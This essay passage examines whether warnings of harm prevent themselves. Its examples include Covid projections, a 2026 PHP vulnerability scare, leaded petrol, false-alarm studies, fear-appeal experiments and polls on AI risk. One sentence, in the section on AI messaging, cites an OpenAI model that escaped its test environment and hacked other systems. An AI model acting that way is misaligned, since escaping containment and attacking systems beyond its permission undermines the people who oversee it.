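China's one-child policy was largely unnecessary. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the policy began. Thailand had no such rule, and its birth rate fell from more than five children per woman to about two between 1970 and 1990. The Chinese government has credited the policy with preventing 400 million births, but most of that decline would probably have happened anyway. Song's projection was arithmetically correct for a birth rate that stayed at three children per woman, but the actual rate was already lower.

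A forecast can be followed by the outcome its author wanted and still do great harm through the response it prompts. People usually judge whether a warning worked by whether the disaster happened, and leave out that harm.

### The Covid-19 projections of March 2020

Few published models have affected policy as visibly as one about Covid-19, though a pandemic is not a technology. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody responded to it, a scenario they described as unlikely. They estimated that about 250,000 people would still die in Britain if it isolated the sick and shielded the old. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. The first wave killed roughly 50,000 people in the UK.

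Critics compare the actual figure of 50,000, when nearly everyone acted, with an estimate of 510,000 for a country where nobody did. The estimate was explicitly presented as a warning.

It is less clear how much of the response the warning caused. By mid-March people had seen the hospitals of northern Italy on television, and many were staying at home before any government told them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries between areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, and the legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. The Imperial numbers may have caused some of the rest by frightening people, but phone records can't separate that fear from fear of the virus itself.

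The Italian province of Bergamo comes closest to showing what happened without a response, because the virus spread there for weeks before anyone noticed. In the spring of 2020, about 6,000 more people than usual died there out of a population of 1.1 million, or roughly one in 180. The Imperial estimate for Britain without a response was one in 130. Bergamo's toll would probably have been higher if it had not eventually locked down, which suggests that the estimate was about right.

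Sweden is a difficult case for the modellers because it closed far less than its neighbours and still had far fewer deaths than projected. In April, researchers who applied a similar model projected at least 96,000 Swedish deaths by 1 July without countermeasures, and around 80,000 under the policies Sweden then had. About 5,500 people had died by that date, roughly a fifteenth of the second projection. Swedes had reduced their contacts much more than the rules required, and the model seems to have badly underestimated this. A forecast that specifies only what the government does can therefore be badly wrong, because the public also responds.

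### The PHP flaws

The PHP scare of October 2026 is a useful case because so many people did not respond in time. Those who did respond took drastic steps. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026) reports that Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation all took sites offline on 21 October. Australia's cyber security agency even took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. The warning clearly caused these shutdowns, since organisations don't take their websites offline without a reason.

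But tens of millions of PHP installations still looked vulnerable two days later, and attackers had already made millions of attempts, though no one had confirmed a successful one, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). If patching prevented the mass takeover, attackers should have taken over the unpatched servers.

Past warnings mostly did not prevent the harm. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October, and that Germany's cyber security agency had found the PHP2Shell flaws harder to exploit than expected. There was still no mass attack four days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Dutch laboratory had logged more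 than 50,000 malicious requests from 70 countries, and that a researcher had watched attackers take control of decoy servers 35 times, using a setup chosen to make this easy. Meanwhile, the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that PHP was behind an attack on a European government agency.

The known damage was small. Attackers broke into 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). About three weeks after the patch, experts interviewed in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. They explained that a working attack depends on the target's memory layout, which is hard to discover from outside without crashing the target.

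For comparison, UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes how attackers began using a flaw in the publishing software WordPress about 90 minutes after its patch came out in July 2026. Exploiting that flaw took only a single anonymous request. The PHP attack was technically difficult, which probably did more than the emergency patching to prevent a mass takeover in October.

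The patches may still prevent harm. The security company Trail of Bits says it has a reliable exploit that it has not released, and Hacktron found that the best AI models could adapt an attack to a new target within hours. Servers patched in October are safe from any attacks that result. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted, and it is too early to be sure.

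### Sound warnings that people ignored

Some very large harms happened after experts had correctly described the danger. Such cases should be rare if accurate warnings usually led people to prevent the harm.

In 1923 American garages began to sell petrol with added lead, which made engines run more smoothly. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public too, so gradually that almost every car would be using it before anyone noticed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied the matter for several months and reported in January 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It asked for more research, which the industry then largely paid for.

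Henderson was right about the danger and about the delay. The United States began to cut the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. As the use of leaded petrol declined between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. A 2022 study estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a combined 824 million IQ points to lead from car exhausts. Herbert Needleman and David Gee tell the story in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

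Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to the drug. In his example, a man with a sore throat buys penicillin and takes too little, which leaves him with resistant bacteria. He infects his wife, and she dies because the drug no longer works. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Researchers attributed 1.27 million deaths worldwide to drug-resistant bacteria in 2019.

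People partly heeded Fleming's warning. Britain made penicillin prescription-only in 1947, and for a few decades new antibiotics arrived faster than bacteria could adapt. Some resistance would have developed however carefully people used the drugs. The warning may have delayed and reduced the harm, but resistance still went on to kill a million people a year.

Both warnings were alarming, and each had an eminent author. Experiments on fear can partly answer what else is needed to make people act. These two cases are enough to show that a correct warning about technology does not reliably prevent the harm it predicts.

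### The study of 88 alleged false alarms

"Pessimistic forecasts tend to prevent themselves" can mean that forecasts of harm are usually self-weakening, and the cases above give that claim reasonable support. It can also mean that most such forecasts fail because people acted on them. Checking that would require counting how many forecasts failed for that reason.

The best-known count of alleged false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's, which appeared in the 2013 *Late lessons* volume and builds on a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). The first volume, in 2001, had described only dangers that people recognised too late. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books, articles and websites for false alarms,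 and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from four works whose authors generally thought that governments regulated too much.

They then checked each case against the science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

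| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu campaign, the American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments missed.

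The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Most people would call the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism a false alarm, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it is not counted here because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule is fair for a study of regulation, but it makes the count a poor guide to how often frightening forecasts are wrong. The table also counts a case as a false alarm only if the risk has been shown to be absent. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41% of the total. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, 4 of 32 were false (one in eight).

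The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the "real" verdicts in 2007, soon after the journal article came out. He liked the idea of an empirical check but argued that the criteria could label a risk real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such a method would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and colleagues published a reply, and in the 2013 chapter the authors concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They remain confident in the main result and published the full list so that others could sort the cases themselves.

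Cox's criticism has some force. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is among the 28 risks classed as real, which many food scientists would dispute. But the study does show, more modestly, that many of the 88 alleged false alarms, such as the destruction of the ozone layer, were not false alarms.

### Why lists cannot give a rate

The 88 cases are all warnings that critics had called false alarms. Even if every verdict in the table is correct, 4 in 88 is how often those critics were right, not the share of all warnings that prove false. The study also did not examine whether regulation had prevented the harm in the 28 cases where the risk was real, so it does not show how often warnings prevent the harm they predict.

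The *Late lessons* volumes have the opposite problem, because their editors looked for early warnings that people failed to heed, and the case studies are mostly of those. Someone who read only these books would conclude that warnings are usually right and are never heeded.

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of failed predictions that technology would end civilisation, from bombers in the 1930s to nuclear winter, overpopulation and pollution. He is right that none of these has destroyed civilisation. But he credits the end of smog and filthy rivers to the normal operation of industry, while also noting that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s. Voters and governments had heard the warnings about pollution by then, so they may have helped prevent at least some of the harm.

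Collecting more examples of past warnings and their outcomes cannot show how often warnings prevent harm. Suppose experts publish 100 warnings about technology. Fifty are false alarms, 30 describe real dangers that people then avert, and 20 describe real dangers that people ignore. A sceptic collects the 80 cases where no disaster happened, and a supporter of precaution collects the 20 where one did. Suppose instead that 80 of the warnings were false alarms and people ignored the same 20 real dangers. Both collectors would have the same lists, but the share of warnings that prevented harm would be zero instead of 30%.

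Memory also biases lists of past warnings. People remember warnings that came true with terrible results or turned out to be ridiculous, but have little reason to remember an engineer who pointed out a fault in time for the manufacturer to fix it. The lists therefore probably leave out many small successes and many false alarms that did little harm, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Whoever compiled a list of past warnings also chose where each warning begins and ends. The 2001 *Late lessons* volume describes the ozone case as a danger that governments were slow to act on, the sceptical literature calls it a scare, and most histories of the Montreal Protocol describe it as a triumph. Each description has some basis in fact, depending on whether one starts in 1974 or 1987 and whether one counts the Antarctic ozone hole as the disaster.

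To estimate how often warnings prevent harm, researchers would have to choose the warnings before knowing how they turned out. They could, for instance, take every forecast of harm from a technology in a fixed set of newspapers, journals and government reports from 1970. They would need to write down what each one predicted and by when, then ask the three questions about every case, including the dull ones. For many cases, there would be no record of what happened where people did nothing.

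## Does alarm make people act?

Henderson's alarming and correct warning about leaded petrol went unheeded for decades. Experiments can help show whether alarm moves people to act, because researchers choose at random who sees a frightening message and can then compare them with people who didn't see it. Most of the historical cases lack such a comparison.

### Belief, worry, support and action

A warning can change what people believe, how much they worry, which policies they support, and what sacrifices they make. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone, worry about it, and tell a pollster that the government should step in, yet never give time or money to the cause. Support for a policy can help, but only if politicians respond to it.

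Most studies don't measure whether people take action that requires much effort, probably because a questionnaire can measure attitudes and intentions in a few minutes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles on frightening vaccination messages. The messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same uptake with or without the frightening content.

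Research on AI also tends to measure what people say rather than what they do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI partly by asking whether people agree with the sentence "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development", though agreeing takes less effort than joining a campaign. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk, who rated the risk, their confidence and the priority the problem deserved. A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* gave people about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The post concludes that outreach is tractable and mentions building a mass movement, but the pilot measured what people said straight after reading,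 not whether they went on to take part in one.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by warning them of danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

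On average, the frightening messages moved people modestly towards the recommended position, by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be further towards that position than one who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. This average combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

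The effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what it recommends or that doing it will work.

| Type of frightening message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
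| Stresses how bad the harm is and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 0.23 | 125 |

In one of the larger experiments in the collection, by Wong and Cappella, frightening anti-smoking messages without an efficacy statement had practically no effect on smokers' intention to quit (−0.01). Adding an efficacy statement raised the effect to 0.81.

The results for behaviour alone are the most relevant to self-defeating forecasts. Messages that stressed only how severe a harm would be changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Most warnings of human extinction strongly emphasise severity. They apply to every reader, but it is hard to make a danger feel personal when it threatens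 everyone equally.

These comparisons call for some caution because the experimenters did not usually assign efficacy statements at random, so studies that included them may have differed in other ways. Also, about four fifths of the samples heard messages about health, and only 13 heard about the environment or society. A smoker can cut the risk of lung cancer by quitting, whatever other smokers do, but no private citizen can reduce the risk from AI by acting alone.

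Critics say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and rarely work, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back several decades. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear reliably made things worse. Going from moderate to high fear made no difference, though only 21 samples tested that. Individual campaigns can still go wrong, since an average over hundreds of samples can include a few failures. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

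### Gloom in 63 countries

The best test of whether gloomy messages make people act comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message was deliberately gloomy. Participants read that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas had barely begun to imagine the terrors ahead.

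Afterwards everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. They could then do a tedious task, which was to search pages of 60 numbers each for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees planted, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. A social media company might measure only sharing, and by that measure the gloomy message was the most effective. Negative headlines also attract clicks, possibly for similar reasons.

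Tree planting may have fallen because people who had already spent several minutes on the survey wanted to leave. The interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the eleven interventions seemed to increase tree planting, but the gloomy one was not among them. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that people felt helpless, since planting a few trees may seem pointless after reading about a catastrophe on that scale. People may also have felt they had done enough by agreeing to share the post, but those who agreed to share also tended to plant more trees, which counts against this explanation.

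The experiment is decent evidence that gloom does not increase effort, and weaker evidence that it reduces it. A linked forecasting exercise also suggests being wary of confident advice on the subject, because behavioural scientists could not accurately predict how the interventions would affect tree planting and did no better than a rule that assumed no effect.

### Messages about AI

Some critics of AI doom worry more that it distracts people than that it paralyzes them. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. On this view, stories about extinction use up concern that people would otherwise have for biased algorithms, fake videos or lost jobs.

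In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

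Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever headlines they had seen.

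This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract newspaper readers, at least over a few minutes. It can't settle whether such talk takes up legislators' time or research funders' budgets, since legislators and funders, unlike readers, have to choose between concerns. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to action than a rating, but their article reports only the ratings.

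In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about AI raised people's estimates of the risk the most, but a hopeful one did more to increase support for regulation, partly by persuading people that regulation would work. That fits the research on efficacy statements. The frightening message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects made Americans less supportive of regulating it.

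The kind of danger a message describes also seems to matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners need to mobilise at least part of the public. Its summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The test recorded responses to messages, not later action such as attending meetings.

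A newer test suggests that campaigners don't have to leave catastrophe out. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends a story in three stages: present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and finally catastrophe. Engagious says this worked with both sexes and both ideologies. These were focus groups, so the results are more useful for choosing words than for estimating how many people those words would persuade.

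### Worried users

Polls show that many Americans are already alarmed about AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

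Three years earlier, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions differ too much from the more recent ones to show a trend, but a clear majority was uneasy about the pace in 2023 and still is.

People have kept using AI even as they have grown more worried about it. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and 48% used it at least monthly, up 6 points in six months. Worry had risen by 13 points among voters under 30, who were three times as likely as those over 65 to be monthly users.

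People can be seriously worried about AI and still use it, because someone who stops using a chatbot gives up something useful and has almost no effect on how fast companies build the next one. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the AP-NORC poll's reporters, uses AI to create assignments and is deeply concerned about what it does to children. She wants regulation, and she would not bring that about by giving up AI herself.

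These polls don't measure voting, donating, protesting or turning down a job, which would be better evidence of how far alarm leads to action. Opposition to data centres may come closest to a test. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. By the autumn, data centres had become a prominent issue in major political races. A data centre is an unusually easy target for people who dislike AI, because it is a single nearby project that a council can refuse. But many opponents are concerned about electricity bills and would object just as much to another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter.

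### Fatalism or mobilisation

There is better evidence that predictions of doom move people to act than that they paralyse them, but mostly for small, clearly described actions. The PHP scare had nearly everything that helps a fear appeal, because the danger was to the listener's own server and an administrator could deal with it that day. Similarly, Americans who heard about the ozone layer in the 1970s could respond by buying a different deodorant.

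Warnings about advanced AI usually give the public much less to act on. Governments and a few companies control the remedy, which would take years of effort. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party on AI, so even people who want a law may doubt that voting will get them a good one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

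Someone who says he can't do anything about a frightening forecast may sound fatalistic, but he may be right about how little influence he has. To test whether fear itself causes inaction, researchers would have to separate it from a realistic sense of powerlessness. They could show two groups the same frightening forecast, give one group the phone number of a legislator with a relevant vote next week, and count the calls. If having the phone number made a large difference, that would suggest people had lacked a specific way to act. If frightened people without the number called less often than people who had seen no forecast, that would be evidence that fear discourages action.

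Measuring only public action may also miss ways that warnings reduce risk. Politicians read polls, and some have passed AI laws since the warnings began, though most of their voters did no more than answer a survey. A forecast of disaster from AI could also reduce the risk by persuading a few hundred engineers, executives and officials. The experiments recruited members of the public, and someone who can delay a model's release may respond quite differently to the same frightening message.

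## What biases forecasts of harm from technology

People sometimes act on warnings, so a forecaster who ignores their response will overestimate the danger. This is one of four arguments that forecasts of harm give disasters too high a probability. The others are that forecasters exaggerate on purpose, that they get more blame for missing a disaster than for a false alarm, and that they cannot foresee solutions nobody has invented yet. All four have some merit, but there are also reasons to expect forecasts to put the probability too low.

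### Leaving out the response

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, which he calls sleepwalk bias. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. The error can be large. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody responds, and there is a 70% chance that people will respond well enough to prevent it. The risk is then 18%, but a forecaster who ignores the response will put it at 60%, more than three times too high.

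Schubert thinks the bias has two main causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. Song Jian could project a Chinese population of four billion by assuming a constant birth rate, but to forecast a falling birth rate he would have needed to understand why families were changing.

The other cause is that people, sometimes including readers, confuse warnings with predictions. For example, many people remember the economist Thomas Malthus for predicting that the world would run out of food. As a commenter on Schubert's post pointed out, Malthus said this would happen if the population grew without limit, and he did not think such growth was inevitable.

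Forecasters also have a motive to blur the difference between predicting a disaster and warning about one. A warning that disaster will come if nobody acts isn't very alarming, because people expect somebody to act on a visible danger. A forecast that disaster is likely despite efforts to prevent it is much more alarming, and Schubert suggests that this may be why people predict disasters instead of warning about them.

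Commenters replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. But Schubert claims only that people expect such disasters more often than they happen, so a counterexample would be a disaster that forecasters wrongly expected someone to prevent. The financial crisis of 2008 probably qualifies, because many traders trusted the authorities to keep the system safe.

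Schubert later added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to tell whether it is coming.
- Voters have more immediate concerns.
- The people who need to cooperate are in conflict, or each can leave the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

He guesses that most people don't adjust their forecasts enough for these conditions. If so, forecasts will be too pessimistic about slow, obvious dangers with a known remedy, such as the year 2000 problem, which had a deadline that everyone knew. They may be too optimistic about sudden or hidden dangers, such as leaded petrol, which did its damage invisibly for decades.

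Nobody has measured how common sleepwalk bias is. The cartoonist Scott Adams proposed a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples were famine, running out of oil and American government debt. Another commenter asked how many of these disasters had really been coming. Someone who predicts a disaster that was never going to happen has misjudged the danger rather than people's response to it, so the forecast isn't an example of sleepwalk bias.

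### Prophecies meant to fail

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people should deliberately give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones (Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He reasoned that modern technology could destroy humanity, that nobody can predict its effects well, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. Because people don't naturally fear for generations they will never meet, he thought they had a duty to imagine the harm and let it frighten them, which he called the heuristics of fear. He considered it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster did not come, because "To have been wrong may be their merit".

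This is an honest rule for making decisions. A town can build its flood wall for the worse of two forecasts without claiming that the worse one is more likely. The Claremont Review of Books defended Jonas along these lines, on the grounds that such predictions have a practical purpose, not a theoretical one. But to decide how much to spend on the wall, the town also needs to know how likely the flood is.

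Jonas also wrote that a government facing ecological collapse might have to tell what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood for the public good, although he hoped the grim truth might inspire people instead. Dinneen argues that these remarks, and similar ones about a well-meaning tyranny, are themselves prophecies of doom, meant to frighten people into consuming less while they could still choose to. If this generous reading is right, it is hard to know which of his statements Jonas believed, and audiences have the same difficulty with forecasters who exaggerate for effect.

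Jonas admitted that his approach was one-sided, and defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. That advice may have justified giving gloomy forecasts to people who were complacent about technology in 1979, but it would also justify reassuring people who are already too frightened.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy worries more about disbelief. He thinks people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, because they regard the future as unreal. His *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that never comes, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for them because they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

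Dupuy concludes that people will believe in a catastrophe only if they see it as fated. But they would then see no point in trying to prevent it, and if they did prevent it, it would not have been fated. Dupuy tries to escape this paradox by leaving a small probability, ε, that prevention fails and the catastrophe happens by accident. People who fear that future then prevent it with probability 1 − ε. This would not work if ε were zero, because they would have nothing to fear.

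Dupuy insists that this is stranger than an ordinary small risk, and compares it to quantum mechanics. But a forecaster would publish the same number either way, and that number resembles the accurate forecast in the earlier examples, which was low but could not be zero. The carpenter helps because he thinks an ark would make a difference, so he doesn't seem to need a special theory of time either.

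Dupuy also accepts that an announcement made to avert a catastrophe is a warning and not strictly a prediction. He gives the example of radio traffic reports, which are meant to keep drivers off the busiest roads. Anyone who scores such announcements as predictions will find them too pessimistic, even if the danger was real.

Neither philosopher has a good answer to the problem of repeated false alarms. As Dupuy notes, successful prevention looks useless afterwards, so a warning that works can damage its author's credibility as much as one that was wrong. If a tenth of the remaining audience stops listening after each apparent false alarm, about 35% are left after ten. Something like this seems to happen with tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings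 had been false. Those forecasters were not exaggerating on purpose, and people would probably lose trust even faster in forecasters who were.

### When a false alarm is the right mistake

A forecaster can also have a good reason to sound an alarm about something that probably won't happen. Suppose that failing to warn of a disaster does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and that an alarm always prevents the disaster. If the probability of disaster is p and a false alarm does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 10p from staying silent and 1 − p from sounding the alarm. Sounding the alarm is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

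If a forecaster considers 110 separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of being real, about 11 will be real and 99 will not. If missing a real danger does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, ignoring all the dangers does about 110 units of harm, while warning about all of them does about 99. The forecaster should therefore warn about every one, even though about nine in ten of the warnings will be false. The more harm a missed disaster does, the more false alarms are worth tolerating.

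| Cost of a missed disaster, compared with a false alarm | Sound the alarm above | Share of alarms at that threshold that are false |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% | 75% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |

So a long record of false alarms doesn't by itself show that someone judges probabilities badly. This argument justifies raising the alarm, but not overstating the probability of harm. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% can say so and still recommend precautions.

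In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) propose separating these two judgments. Intelligence analysts would estimate how likely an attack is, and elected officials would decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing an attack. Officials may not want to make that decision, because few politicians would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb. But zero tolerance, taken literally, means accepting an unlimited number of false alarms.

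The blame a forecaster gets for a mistake may also be out of proportion to the harm it does to everyone else. Suppose a missed disaster does society three times as much harm as a false alarm but brings the forecaster ten times as much blame. To minimize blame, the forecaster will sound the alarm when the probability of disaster reaches about 9%, though society would be better off if the forecaster waited until 25%.

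Blame can make forecasters either more or less willing to warn of danger. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency that has missed something starts to warn more readily, gets a reputation for crying wolf, and then becomes too reluctant to warn. These shifts do not make the agency better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

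The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same reasoning when he asked experts about their failed predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some said "I made the right mistake", meaning that it was better to overestimate a threat than to underestimate it. Tetlock later heard experts say much the same about the Iraq War, according to a Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks (2007). Other defences in the book were that the prediction had almost been right, that the event was still coming, or that politics was too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that people who had begun by thinking they were good forecasters ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

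The arithmetic above shows that this defence can be sound. An expert who put the risk at 10% and called for precautions can fairly use it, but one who said the disaster was almost certain cannot, because the harm from failing to predict a disaster is not evidence that it is coming. If the expert has made enough forecasts, one can also check whether the forecasts were calibrated.

The Iraq estimate was partly defensible. A passage quoted in *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* endorses political scientist Robert Jervis's view that the agencies' conclusion was both reasonable and wrong. Jervis also found errors that the agencies could have corrected, which would have made them less certain. The false alarm did harm, since it helped to justify a war. Anyone who uses the ten-to-one argument has to show that a false alarm would do as little harm as the argument assumes.

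### Solutions nobody has thought of

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people know, and nobody can predict scientifically what they will discover. Doing so would mean already knowing it. The physicist David Deutsch used a similar argument against pessimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A forecaster can describe a future problem using today's knowledge, but the solution may depend on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts that try to go beyond what anyone can know therefore tend to be too gloomy.

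Deutsch recalls hearing in the 1970s that colour television could not last. The screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red light, and the known reserves would eventually run out. Manufacturers later replaced those screens with liquid crystal displays, which worked differently. The forecast assumed that people would keep making televisions the same way.

Dupuy also thinks that nobody can predict events that depend on future knowledge, but he considers this a reason for more fear. Small accidents early in a technology's development can grow into large, unforeseeable effects. Ecosystems can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse suddenly, and the first clear signs of trouble appear only when it is too late.

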